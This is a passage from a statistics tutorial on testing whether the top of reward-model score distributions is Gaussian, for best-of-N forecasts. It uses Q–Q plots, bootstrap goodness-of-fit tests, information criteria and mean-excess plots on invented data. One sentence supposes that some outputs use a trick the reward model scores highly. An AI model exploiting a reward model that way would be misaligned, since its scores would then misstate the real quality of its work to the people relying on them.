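| 6 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 16 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| 7 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 17.2 | 17.1 | 18 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 9 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 19 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

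All but the top two scores lie within 0.25 of their predicted values. On paper this looks like an excellent fit.

The choice of plotting position affects the top of the plot. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) uses i/(k + 1) instead of (i − ½)/k, which lowers the highest predicted score from 21.2 to 20.4. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, suggest using the median of each ranked score, which gives 20.8. The score of 21.9 is therefore 0.7 above the line with (i − ½)/k, 1.5 with i/(k + 1) and 1.1 with the median. At the fifth rank, (i − ½)/k and i/(k + 1) differ by only 0.1. Any of the three is acceptable if the analyst uses the same one for simulated data.

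### Why a normal Q–Q plot of all the scores answers a different question

Most statistical software draws a normal Q–Q plot of the whole sample, with a reference line based on all the scores. That plot checks whether the whole distribution is normal. Aouad and colleagues draw it for four prompts, using all 8,192 scores for each and standardising them by their mean and standard deviation. This is the right plot for their theory, which treats all rewards as normal. It is less suited to studying V_N at large N, which depends on the upper tail. A long lower tail has no influence on the best of 1,000 outputs, but it inflates the standard deviation and tilts the line, so a Gaussian upper tail can appear to depart from it.

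When the tail-mass condition fixes 1 − Φ(z_u) at k/m, the product p(1 − Φ(z_u)) equals (i − ½)/m, so the tail plot uses the same standard normal levels as the top k points in the ordinary plot of all m scores. The tail plot is therefore the upper right corner of the ordinary plot, enlarged, with a reference line fitted only to that corner.

Another mistake is to pass only the tail scores to a standard normal Q–Q function. The function treats them as a complete normal sample, so it compares the lowest score with the far left end of a bell curve. But a truncated normal has no left tail, because its density is highest at the threshold and falls from there. The plot therefore curves upwards even when the Gaussian-tail assumption is exactly true.

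### Bends, kinks and staircases

When the observed scores are on the vertical axis, the local slope of the points shows how spread out the scores are compared with the model. If the software puts the observed scores on the horizontal axis, all the readings below are reversed.

If the points bend upwards at the right-hand end, the highest scores are further apart than the truncated normal predicts, and the tail is heavier than normal. The forecast for large N will then be too low. If the points bend downwards and flatten, the tail is lighter than normal or has an upper limit. A reward model that maps its scores into the range 0 to 1 would produce this pattern as the best outputs approach 1.

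A bend at the left-hand end of the plot, next to the threshold, probably means that the threshold is too low and the fit includes some scores from the body of the distribution. Raising the threshold should remove the bend.

A step or kink in the middle of the plot suggests a second group of outputs. Suppose six of twenty outputs use a trick that the reward model scores highly. Their points would sit above a vertical gap and might follow a line with a different slope. Reading the outputs on both sides of the gap is the quickest way to find out what separates them.

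Tied scores make the plot look like a staircase. SAS's *Interpretation of Quantile-Quantile and Probability Plots*, a software manual page that tabulates such patterns, attributes plateaus and gaps to rounded or discrete data. For reward scores, many short, regular steps suggest a coarse number format such as bfloat16, while one long plateau usually means that the language model produced the same answer several times. The page also cites a warning by the statistician John Chambers and colleagues that departures from a straight line can be due to chance. With only twenty points, chance could produce most of the patterns above.

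### Why the top few points wander

Even if the fitted curve for the invented data were exactly right, the points would scatter around the line. The share of the tail above the i-th highest of k scores varies from sample to sample, following a Beta(i, k − i + 1) distribution, which *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* uses to build its bands. Putting the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points of that distribution into the formula in step 3 gives a 95 per cent range for each score.

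| Rank | Observed | Predicted | Range containing 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 to 24.7 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 17.8 to 22.1 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 to 19.5 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 to 17.7 |
| 20 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.1 to 15.5 |

The range for the highest score is more than six points wide, against less than half a point for the lowest. Scores near the threshold are densely packed, so their neighbours limit how much they can vary, while the highest score has nothing above it to limit it. *Weak limits for exploratory plots in the analysis of extremes* (2010) derives confidence bounds for Q–Q plots of the top k values. Its bound also grows without limit towards the extreme end, so the derivation has to leave that end out.

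The two highest invented scores are 19.4 and 21.9. Under the fitted curve, when the second-highest score is 19.4, the highest exceeds 21.9 with probability 16 per cent, so the gap of 2.5 is less unusual than it looks in a list.

Neighbouring points are also correlated. If the third-highest score is unusually high, the two scores above it must be at least as high. A run of four or five points above the line is therefore much weaker evidence than four or five independent deviations would be.

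A bend in the plot can be small and still matter. Suppose the twenty scores lay exactly where an exponential tail with the same mean excess (1.915 above 15.1) would put them, with no sampling noise. Algorithm 1 would fit a normal curve that passes 0.65 below the highest point and within 0.2 of every other. In a plot of this size, the only visible sign of the exponential tail would be one slightly high point, even though such a tail substantially changes the forecast for N = 10,000. The top invented score lies about as far above its prediction, at 0.66.

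### Drawing a simulated envelope

The ranges in the table treat μ and σ as known. In practice the analyst has estimated both from the same twenty scores, and the fit has already moved the line towards the points. A fair envelope has to repeat that step. For the invented data:

1. Draw 200 values from a normal distribution with μ = 9.98 and σ = 4.01, and keep the highest twenty.
2. Apply Algorithm 1 to those twenty, which gives new estimates μ* and σ*.
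3. Convert each of the twenty values x to (x − μ*)/σ*.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. At each rank, find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the converted values.
5. Multiply these limits by 4.01, add 9.98, and draw them on the plot.

Simulating the body as normal in step 1 does no harm, even if the real body is not normal. If the top 20 per cent of the real distribution is Gaussian, about forty of 200 scores come from that part, almost always including the highest twenty.

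This is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates from the fitted model and refits it to each simulated sample. *A goodness-of-fit diagnostic for count data derived from half-normal plots* (2024) credits the simulated envelope to Atkinson in 1985 and describes the same cycle of simulating, refitting and taking percentiles at each rank. *Global simulation envelopes for diagnostic plots in regression models* (2022) applies the method to regression residuals. *How long should a block be?* (2026), a paper on extreme-value analysis, recommends it for Q–Q plots and says the simulation should account for any rounding and truncation in the data. For bfloat16 scores, that means rounding the simulated values to the same steps as the scores before refitting.

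Algorithm 1 fixes z, so shifting or stretching all the scores changes μ* and σ* to match and leaves the converted values in step 3 unchanged. One simulation with μ = 0 and σ = 1 therefore works for every prompt with the same m and k, as long as rounding is negligible. The free maximum-likelihood fit needs a new simulation for each prompt, because its tail has a different shape for each z.

*A duration-augmented binary Markov chain for rainfall occurrence with long dry spells* (2026) skips the refit and simulates spell lengths with the parameters held at their fitted values, which is simpler but makes the envelope too wide. Weine and colleagues measured the effect for ordinary normal samples. They built bands to reject 5 per cent of samples when the true mean and standard deviation are known, then used them with estimated values. With the usual sample mean and standard deviation, the bands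 rejected 0.1 per cent of samples of 100 observations and only 1.1 per cent of samples of 10,000. With the median and the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread, the error went the other way and the same bands rejected about 10 per cent. So the simulation must use the same estimator as the real fit.

Refitting narrows the envelope at the top because an extreme score raises the standard deviation used to judge it. None of twenty numbers can lie more than √19, or 4.36, standard deviations above their mean (dividing by 20 in the variance). In the invented data, this limits the refitted envelope to at most 17.015 + 4.36 × 1.649, or 24.2, while the range with fixed parameters extends to 24.7.

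The same effect can hide a real outlier, so a second reference line is useful. By default, the statistical language R draws the line through the lower and upper quartiles of the points. For the twenty tail scores, this line has slope 4.21 and intercept 9.68, and it does not depend on the value of the highest score. It predicts 21.5 for the top point, close to the actual score of 21.9. The highest score therefore agrees with the middle of the tail, and its good fit under Algorithm 1 is not just a result of its influence on σ.

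In an envelope built rank by rank, each point has a 5 per cent chance of falling outside its own limits, so the chance that at least one of twenty does is much higher. To correct this, Weine and colleagues use the same, smaller error rate at every rank, chosen so that only 5 per cent of samples leave the band anywhere. An analyst can do this with the existing simulated samples by widening the percentiles until 95 per cent of the samples stay inside the band at all ranks. Their R package, qqconf, computes such bands quickly for any distribution with a quantile function, but it corrects for estimated parameters only for a normal distribution.

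An analyst can also use people's judgement to calibrate a plot. Loy, Follett and Hofmann (2015), in *Variations of Q-Q Plots*, hid the plot of a real sample among plots of simulated ones and asked 674 online participants to pick the odd one out. The real samples had 20 to 75 observations and came from t distributions, which have power-law tails. The heaviest tails, with two degrees of freedom, always stood out in the standard design, but most samples with ten degrees of freedom went undetected. In one example, all 33 viewers picked the real data when the simulated samples were standard normal, but only 3 of 27 did when the simulated samples had a standard deviation estimated from the data. Fitting the scale leaves only differences in shape, which are often small at these sample sizes. An analyst can easily run this test by placing the real plot among nineteen simulated ones, where a colleague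 who is guessing has a 5 per cent chance of picking it.

Loy and colleagues also tested differenced plots, which show observed minus predicted values, so the reference line is horizontal. Viewers rejected normality in 24 of 48 line-ups with this design and in 29 with an ordinary plot and band. Weine and colleagues nevertheless recommend the differenced plot for large data sets, where the band on an ordinary plot becomes so narrow that it is hard to tell from the line. Both findings are plausible at different sample sizes. The ordinary plot is better for twenty tail scores, but with a thousand, the differenced plot shows detail that the ordinary one hides.

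### The limits of R²

R², the squared correlation between observed and predicted values, is almost always high in a Q–Q plot, because sorting makes both sets of values rise together. The R² of 0.988 for the twenty invented scores is therefore only weak evidence of a good fit.

The same twenty scores have an R² of 0.990 against the quantiles of an exponential distribution, 0.002 higher than against those of the truncated normal. NIST calls the correlation a useful measure for ranking candidate distributions, and by that measure the exponential would rank first here. The two models' forecasts would diverge as N grew. But the top score alone accounts for 44 per cent of the variation among the twenty, so R² largely reflects where that one point fell.

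Even with unlimited data, and therefore no sampling noise, the squared correlation (R²) between the quantiles of an exponential tail and those of a truncated normal is about 0.98 for the top 20 per cent and 0.986 for the top 10 per cent. R² is lower for tails that differ more from a truncated normal. In the top 10 per cent, it is 0.84 for a uniform tail and about 0.8 for a power law with exponent four. R² can therefore reveal a hard upper limit or a very heavy tail in a large sample, but an analyst who accepts any value above 0.98 will also accept an exponential tail.

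The same problem is well known in power-law fitting. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that a straight-line fit can have a high R² even when the distribution is nothing like a power law, so R² has very little power as a test. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes a study of links between blogs in which a straight line on logarithmic axes had an R² of 0.898, although the data were visibly curved and a log-normal distribution fitted far better. These are log–log plots rather than Q–Q plots, but both kinds compare two sequences that are bound to be correlated.

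R² needs a reference value that shows how high it usually is when the model is true. For complete normal samples, NIST's *Critical Values of the Normal PPCC Distribution* tabulates the correlation below which only 5 per cent of samples fall. Squaring the tabulated values gives these limits for R²:

| Sample size | R² below which 5% of normal samples fall |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.953 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

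An R² of 0.99 is unremarkable for 20 observations but clear evidence against normality for 1,000. The limits for a full normal sample do not apply to a truncated tail, where the highest score has more influence and R² varies more. The right limit is the 5th percentile of R² across the runs of the envelope simulation. *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* (2009) includes correlations of this kind among its formal tests for power-law tails.

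The R² for a whole sample is not a useful benchmark for the R² in its tail, because the two values come from different ranges, sample sizes and fitted models. Li and colleagues compare a normal curve fitted to all 5,000 scores with a truncated normal fitted to the top 20 per cent, and take the higher tail values, both above 0.99, as confirmation of a Gaussian tail. But skew in the body of the distribution lowers the whole-sample R² without affecting the tail R², so a non-Gaussian tail can easily have the higher R². The useful benchmarks for their tail values are the 0.98 expected from an exponential tail and the range of R² in simulated truncated-normal tails of 1,000 scores.

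### What a straight line leaves untested

A straight plot supports the shape part of the Gaussian-tail assumption. It provides almost no evidence for the tail-mass condition.

When μ and σ come from the free fit, the plot does not use the share of outputs above the threshold. The earlier example, in which a fifth of attempts succeed, therefore gives a straight plot with z_u = 0, even though it breaks the condition.

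Algorithm 1 does use the share, by setting z_u to 1.28. The shape of a truncated normal depends on z_u, so with unlimited data a perfectly straight plot would also confirm the tail-mass condition. But this dependence is so weak that a line with a free slope and intercept absorbs nearly all of it. In the same example, the squared correlation between the true tail quantiles and those for z_u = 1.28 is about 0.99. In a noise-free plot of twenty points, no point would be more than about 0.1 from Algorithm 1's line, while sampling noise moves the top point by far more.

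To make the plot sensitive to the missing condition, we can take μ and σ from the free fit but compute the predicted scores from ranks in the whole sample, as μ + σΦ⁻¹(1 − (i − ½)/m). We then compare the points with the line of equality instead of fitting a new line. In the example with a fifth of attempts solved, the points near the threshold then fall far below the line, at 5 instead of 6.28.

For the invented data, whose free fit had μ = 10.57 and σ = 3.88, this version predicts 15.6 for the lowest tail score and 21.5 for the highest. The observed scores are 15.2 and 21.9, so the points start 0.4 below the line and end 0.4 above it. These gaps don't justify rejecting the condition here, because the free fit is so unstable with twenty scores.

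## Goodness-of-fit statistics when the parameters are estimated

A goodness-of-fit statistic measures how far the tail scores are from the fitted curve. It is easy to compute, but deciding whether it is too large takes more care because the analyst fitted the curve to the same scores.

### Three statistics on a common scale

The usual statistics compare data with a uniform distribution, so each tail score s is first converted to a value between 0 and 1:

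U = [Φ((s − μ)/σ) − Φ(z_u)] / [1 − Φ(z_u)], with z_u = (u − μ)/σ.

U is the share of the fitted tail that lies below s. If the truncated normal is right, the U values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best choice for u is the highest score outside the tail, 15.1 in the invented data, because it keeps every U in that range. The score of 17.9 then has U = 0.76, while 14 of the 20 tail scores (0.70) lie below it.

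That gap of 0.06 is the largest in the invented data, so it is the **Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic**, D. With the U values sorted from lowest to highest, D is the largest of all the differences i/k − U₍ᵢ₎ and U₍ᵢ₎ − (i − 1)/k. It usually responds most to errors in the middle of the tail because, as *Power-law distributions in empirical data* explains, both curves must run from 0 to 1, which leaves little room for a gap near the ends.

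The **Cramér–von Mises statistic**, W², adds up the squared gaps over the whole range instead of taking the largest:

W² = 1/(12k) + Σ [U₍ᵢ₎ − (2i − 1)/(2k)]².

The **Anderson–Darling statistic**, A², also adds up squared gaps, but it first divides each by its variance. At a point t between 0 and 1, the share of k uniform values below t has variance t(1 − t)/k, which is small near both ends. Dividing by t(1 − t) therefore gives a small gap near an end as much weight as a larger one in the middle. The formula is

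A² = −k − (1/k) Σ (2i − 1)[ln U₍ᵢ₎ + ln(1 − U₍ₖ₊₁₋ᵢ₎)].

Anderson and Darling derived the large-sample distributions for both weightings in *Asymptotic Theory of Certain "Goodness of Fit" Criteria Based on Stochastic Processes* (1952). Their follow-up, *A Test of Goodness of Fit* (1954), describes the weighted test as sensitive to discrepancies in the tails rather than near the median.

For best-of-N forecasts, this weighting is only half right. The lower end of the converted scale is the region just above the threshold, which has little influence on V_1000. Upper-tail versions of Anderson–Darling put the extra weight only on the highest scores. Chernobai, Rachev and Fabozzi (2005), in *Composite Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Left-Truncated Loss Samples*, divide the squared gap by (1 − t)², which gives

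A²_up = 2 Σ ln(1 − U₍ᵢ₎) + (1/k) Σ [1 + 2(k − i)] / (1 − U₍ᵢ₎).

Lach (2024) credits an upper-tail weighting to Sinclair, Spurr and Ahmad in 1987. Dividing by 1 − t instead of (1 − t)² puts less weight on the upper tail.

| Statistic | Squared gap divided by | Average if the model is true and its parameters are known | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 1 | 1/6 | 0.012 |
| Anderson–Darling | t(1 − t) | 1 | 0.10 |
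| Upper tail, mild | 1 − t | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Upper tail, strong | (1 − t)² | infinite | 1.14 |

The strong version has an infinite average, as the last row shows. The highest score alone contributes 1/(k(1 − U₍ₖ₎)), which is 3.4 in the invented data and would exceed 20 in about one sample in twenty if the Gaussian model were true. A test can still use this statistic because it needs only the percentiles, but the result depends heavily on where that one score falls.

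Chernobai and colleagues fitted a truncated log-normal distribution to 222 catastrophe insurance claims above $25 million, and the fit looked worse the more weight the test gave to the largest claims. The p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large if the model is true, was 0.24 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 0.11 for Cramér–von Mises, 0.07 for Anderson–Darling and 0.02 for the strong upper-tail version.

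Chernobai and colleagues also tried an upper-tail test based on the single largest weighted gap, which can disagree with the test based on squared gaps. For 849 losses from legal disputes and similar events, a Pareto fit had a p-value above 0.995 on the largest-gap test and 0.048 on the squared-gap test. They conclude that the Pareto fits the upper tail very well, but only the first p-value supports this. An analyst should choose the statistic before looking at the results. Ordinary Anderson–Darling is a reasonable default, with the mild upper-tail version as a supplement.

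### Why the published critical values are wrong

A critical value is the level that a test statistic exceeds in, say, 5 per cent of samples when the model is true. Standard tables of critical values are calculated for a distribution that is fully known in advance. Lilliefors (1967) pointed out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov table is invalid when a parameter is estimated from the sample, and used simulation to produce a new table for normal data with unknown mean and variance. Darling (1955), in *The Cramer-Smirnov Test in the Parametric Case*, had already treated the Cramér–von Mises test with one estimated parameter.

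Fitting moves the curve towards the data. A sample that happens to have a high mean gets a curve with a high mean, so the gaps between the curve and the data are smaller than they would be with the true curve. The old tables describe those larger gaps, so using them to judge a fitted curve makes almost any model look acceptable.

We also take the threshold u from the data, setting it at the 21st-highest score, so the observed and fitted tails agree at u by construction.

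Simulation does not solve the problem unless it includes the fitting. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, simulated critical values for complete normal samples in two ways. In one, they compared every simulated sample with the same fixed curve. In the other, they refitted the mean and standard deviation to each sample. These are their 5 per cent critical values for samples of 5,000:

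| Statistic | Same curve throughout | Refitted each time |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (D multiplied by the square root of the sample size) | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Anderson–Darling | 2.51 | 0.76 |

An Anderson–Darling statistic of 1.5 would pass using the cutoff in the first column and clearly fail using the cutoff in the second. More data does not close the gap between the two cutoffs. For samples of ten, they were 2.77 and 0.74.

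The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, tests 75 uniform draws for normality. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.112, and its p-value is 0.28 if the fitted parameters are treated as known but 0.02 if they are refitted to each simulated sample. An analyst who skipped the refitting would accept a normal model for uniform data, an error that favors anyone hoping to confirm a Gaussian tail.

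The refitted column can't be used for tail scores either, because it applies only to complete normal samples. A truncated normal fit needs its own critical values, and for some fits no single table can supply them. *Maximum likelihood estimation for left-truncated log-logistic distributions with a given truncation point* (2022) reports that the critical values for a truncated Weibull distribution depend on the sample size, the truncation point and the parameters.

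### The parametric bootstrap

The remedy is the same cycle of simulating and refitting that produced the envelope for the Q–Q plot. For a test, each cycle yields one statistic:

1. Fit μ and σ to the k tail scores. Take u as the highest score outside the tail.
2. Convert the tail scores to U values and compute the chosen statistic, T.
3. Draw m values from the fitted normal curve. Keep the highest k as the simulated tail and the next highest as its threshold, u*.
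4. Fit μ* and σ* to the simulated tail by the same method as in step 1. Convert the simulated scores with μ*, σ* and u*, and compute the statistic again, T*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, and let b be the number of times that T* is at least as large as T.
6. The p-value is p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding 1 to both counts treats the real sample as one more draw from the model and prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of simulations could justify. SciPy's default for B is 9,999. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* gives the rule of thumb that a p-value accurate to within ε needs about 1/(4ε²) simulations, or 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.01.

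With Algorithm 1, the distribution of T* does not depend on μ or σ, so one simulation can again be used for every prompt with the same m and k. For the same reason, the bootstrap is accurate with only twenty tail scores, apart from simulation error, as long as the threshold score and all scores above it come from the Gaussian part of the distribution. For other fits, the bootstrap is justified by a large-sample theorem, such as the one in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025).

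The free maximum-likelihood fit is harder to handle because some simulated tails will have no finite solution. Those tails should stay in the simulation, with the exponential limit as their fit, because discarding them would remove the heaviest-looking samples and distort the p-value.

Chernobai and colleagues simulate k values directly from the fitted curve above a fixed threshold, which suits their data because the threshold is a reporting limit set in advance. When the threshold u is instead set by rank in the sample, step 3 lets it vary as it would in a new sample.

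If the analyst chose the threshold by searching for a good fit, the simulation must repeat that search on each full simulated data set. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* draws each simulated value from the fitted tail with probability k/m, and otherwise picks it at random from the real scores below the threshold. The real lower scores are included because the new search may choose a lower threshold, inside the body of the distribution.

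Algorithm 1 is rarely too slow, because it computes only a mean and a variance for each simulated tail. For slower fits and large samples, *Goodness-of-fit testing based on a weighted bootstrap* (2012) offers a faster alternative. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (2025) shows that resampling the real data can also work, provided the statistic measures how much each resample's gaps differ from the original ones. Recomputing the ordinary statistic on resampled data would be wrong, because those data need not follow the model being tested.

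The invented data have A² = 0.10, far below the average of 1 for a curve with known parameters and low even for one with estimated parameters, so the bootstrap p-value should be close to 1. These scores were invented to lie near a curve, and real samples seldom fit a curve this closely. The high p-value doesn't make the forecast reliable, because V_1000 falls by 1.8 points when the top score is left out.

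### Testing the right hypothesis

The Shapiro–Wilk test, a popular test of normality that is easy to run in statistical packages, compares the sorted data with the values expected from a normal sample. The title of Shapiro and Wilk's original paper ends with "complete samples", and this restriction matters here because we are testing only the top of the distribution.

Running the test on all 200 scores has the same flaw as using a normal Q–Q plot of the whole sample, since the body of the distribution can cause a rejection. Passing the test is not reassuring either, because most of the scores are irrelevant to V_1000.

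Any normality test run on the twenty tail scores alone, including SciPy's Anderson–Darling test for normal data, compares them with a complete normal distribution instead of a truncated one. The top tenth of a normal distribution has a skewness of 1.39, while a complete normal distribution has a skewness of 0. With enough tail scores, the test will therefore always reject normality, even when the full score distribution is normal.

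A sample is truncated if we don't know how many values fell below the threshold, and censored if we know how many there were but not what they were. Chernobai and colleagues have truncated data, so they estimate the number of missing values from the fitted curve. With reward scores, we know the actual number, so we can check the tail-mass condition.

If the free fit puts probability Q above the threshold, it implies k(1 − Q)/Q scores below. For the invented data, Q is 0.122, which implies about 144 scores below the threshold, while the actual number is 180. In the example where a fifth of attempts succeed, the curve for the solutions has half its probability above u, so a tail of 20 scores would imply only 20 below, compared with the actual 180. The analyst can use this implied number as the statistic T in the bootstrap, with the free fit in steps 1 and 4, and count deviations in both directions.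 With twenty tail scores the simulated range will be wide, but the test addresses the condition directly.

*Truncated Cramér-von Mises test of normality* (2017) cites versions of the Cramér–von Mises test for censored normal data, and *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Censored and Truncated Data* (2026) develops general tests for censored and truncated data.

### Many prompts

If an analyst tests 128 prompts at the 5 per cent level and every tail is Gaussian, an average of 6.4 tests will reject. Between 2 and 11 rejections would be unremarkable, and the chance of none is about 0.1 per cent. It would be a mistake to list the six rejected prompts as exceptions or to use one accepted prompt as an illustration of Gaussian tails.

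A histogram of all 128 p-values is more informative. If the model is true for every prompt and the bootstrap is correct, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A peak near 0 means that some prompts have non-Gaussian tails. A general shift towards low values suggests that many prompts share a departure too small for any single test to detect. Too many values near 1 often mean that the bootstrap did not refit the parameters to each simulated sample.

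The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can test whether the p-values are uniform. The published table of critical values is valid here because the uniform distribution has no parameters to estimate. With 128 independent p-values, the 5 per cent critical value is 1.36/√128, or 0.12.

To find out which prompts fail, the analyst can control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/128, then rejects the i prompts with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false-discovery rate at or below 5 per cent.

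A single failing prompt would need a p-value below 0.0004. With B = 999 the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure could never reject one prompt on its own. B = 9,999 is enough. Failing to reject a prompt does not show that the top of its score distribution is Gaussian, especially when the test used only a few tail scores.

### Large samples

No real tail is exactly normal, so every test will reject normality given enough scores. The smallest gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of tail scores, so a hundred times as many scores make it possible to detect a gap one tenth the size.

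Rounding alone can cause a rejection. Suppose the tail follows the curve fitted to the invented data, but the reward model rounds its scores to steps of 0.125. Near the threshold, each step holds about 5.5 per cent of the tail scores. The observed distribution jumps by that amount at each step while the fitted curve rises smoothly, which leaves a gap of about 2.7 per cent. With a few thousand tail scores, this gap is enough to cause a rejection, although the rounding has almost no effect on V_1000. Rounding the simulated values in step 3 removes this problem, but other harmless departures from the fitted curve will remain.

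For large samples, the size of the departure from a Gaussian matters more than the p-value. If fitting a more flexible curve changes V_1000 by only 0.02 standard deviations, a p-value of 0.0001 is no reason to abandon the Gaussian tail. With twenty scores, however, the test can easily miss a departure large enough to make the forecast badly wrong.

### AIC and BIC only rank candidates

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, compare models by their likelihood, the probability density that a fitted model assigns to the observed scores:

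AIC = 2p − 2 ln L and BIC = p ln k − 2 ln L,

where L is the maximised likelihood and p here is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better. Both criteria penalise extra parameters, and BIC does so more strongly once there are eight or more scores.

For the twenty invented tail scores, with 15.1 as the threshold, the values are:

| Tail model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
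| Truncated normal with the tail-mass condition | 1 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Truncated normal, both parameters free | 2 | 69.5 | 71.5 |

The truncated normal with the tail-mass condition comes first, but it leads the exponential by only 0.5. That corresponds to a likelihood 1.3 times as high, which is hardly any evidence. The exponential was ahead by R² on the same scores, so with this little data the order depends on the measure.

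One candidate always has the lowest AIC, even if none of them fits. An AIC value on its own doesn't measure fit either, because it changes with the sample size and the units of the scores. AIC is useful only for comparing models fitted to the same scores, where a difference of 10 is substantial whether the values are near 70 or near 2,000. Rounded averages can hide such differences. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, nine families fitted to one reward model's scores for wrong answers all have a mean AIC of 2,000 to two significant figures, while their Anderson–Darling pass rates range from under 1 to 67 per cent.

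AIC can rank a truncated normal above an exponential even when both are wrong, so an analyst who relies on AIC should also run a bootstrap test on the higher-ranked model. The bootstrap test can reject a truncated normal without identifying a better model.

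## Testing for heavier and lighter tails

An analyst can look for alternatives to a Gaussian tail by fitting other tails to the same scores and comparing the forecasts. The exponential is the natural one to try first, because it is very hard to distinguish from a Gaussian tail in a small sample.

### The Gaussian and the exponential

Suppose an exponential tail agrees with a standard normal at two points, so that under both curves one output in 10 exceeds 1.28 and one in 100 exceeds 2.33. Between those points, the levels for any given share differ by less than 0.06. Further out, they separate:

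| Share of outputs above the level | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4.42 |

The expected best scores separate too. V_1000 is 3.24 for the Gaussian and 3.63 for the exponential, and V_10,000 is 3.85 and 4.68.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this divergence with a single parameter, θ, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. If the probability of exceeding a level t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), the expected maximum of N draws grows like (ln N)^(1/θ). A normal tail has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and values below 1 give heavy tails. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 outputs multiplies ln N by 1.33, so the leading term of the maximum grows by 15 per cent when θ = 2, 33 per cent when θ = 1 and 78 per cent when θ = ½.

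An exponential tail is very easy to fit. Its only parameter is the average amount by which scores exceed the threshold, which is 1.915 above 15.1 in the invented data. If a share α of outputs exceeds u and the mean excess is β, then

V_N ≈ u + β[ln(αN) + 0.577],

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. For the invented data, this gives V_1000 = 15.1 + 1.915 × 5.18 = 25.0 and V_10,000 = 29.4. The Gaussian forecasts were 23.0 and 25.4.

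Twenty scores are too few to show which forecast is better. The log-likelihood of the exponential is about 0.25 below that of the truncated normal with the tail-mass condition. If the tail were Gaussian, the truncated normal would lead by 0.23 on average in samples of twenty, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the tail were exponential, the exponential would lead by 0.30 on average. The observed lead is about what a Gaussian tail would produce, but an exponential tail could easily produce it too. Telling the two apart reliably takes hundreds of tail scores.

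As shown earlier, the Gaussian forecast is very sensitive to the top score of 21.9, but the choice of tail matters even more at N = 10,000. Removing that score lowers the Gaussian forecast of V_10,000 by 2.3, while switching to an exponential tail raises the forecast by 4.0.

A log-survival plot shows the difference between the two tails. It puts the score on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the share of outputs above that score on the vertical axis. An exponential tail is a straight line, a normal tail bends downwards, and a power law gradually flattens. *Whether or Where?* recommends plotting the scores of incorrect answers this way to find out what kind of errors a reward model makes.

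### The mean-excess plot

The mean excess above a threshold u is

M(u) = E[S − u | S > u],

the average amount by which scores above u exceed it. As u rises, M(u) falls for a normal tail, stays constant for an exponential tail and rises for a power law. For a standard normal, it is 0.56 when u cuts off the top 20 per cent, 0.47 at the top 10 per cent and 0.34 at the top 1 per cent. An exponential tail that starts at 0.47 stays there. The fourth-power tail from the earlier comparison also has a mean excess of 0.47 at the top 10 per cent, but 0.84 at the top 1 per cent.

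The plot uses each observed score in turn as a threshold and shows the mean excess, which is the average amount by which the scores above the threshold exceed it. As Ghosh and Resnick (2010) describe in *When does the mean excess plot look linear?*, analysts usually check whether the points become straight above some threshold, then whether the slope is positive, negative or zero. A normal tail does not quite fit this scheme, because its mean excess falls more and more slowly as the threshold rises. The slope is −0.22 at the threshold for the top 20 per cent of scores, −0.17 for the top 10 per cent and −0.10 for the top 1 per cent. Over a short range, the curve looks like a straight line with a slight downward slope.

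The table below gives four of the points for the invented data. The Gaussian column uses the fit from Algorithm 1, and the exponential value would be 1.92 at every point.

| Threshold | Scores above it | Mean excess | Gaussian fit | Mean excess without the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | 20 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 15.6 | 15 | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| 16.6 | 10 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| 17.9 | 5 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.78 |

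The mean excess falls much as the Gaussian fit predicts, but this is weak evidence against an exponential tail. If the tail were exponential, the average of five excesses would have a standard error of 1.915/√5, or 0.86, so a value of 1.42 would not be unusual. The points are also strongly correlated, as are the refits at several thresholds.

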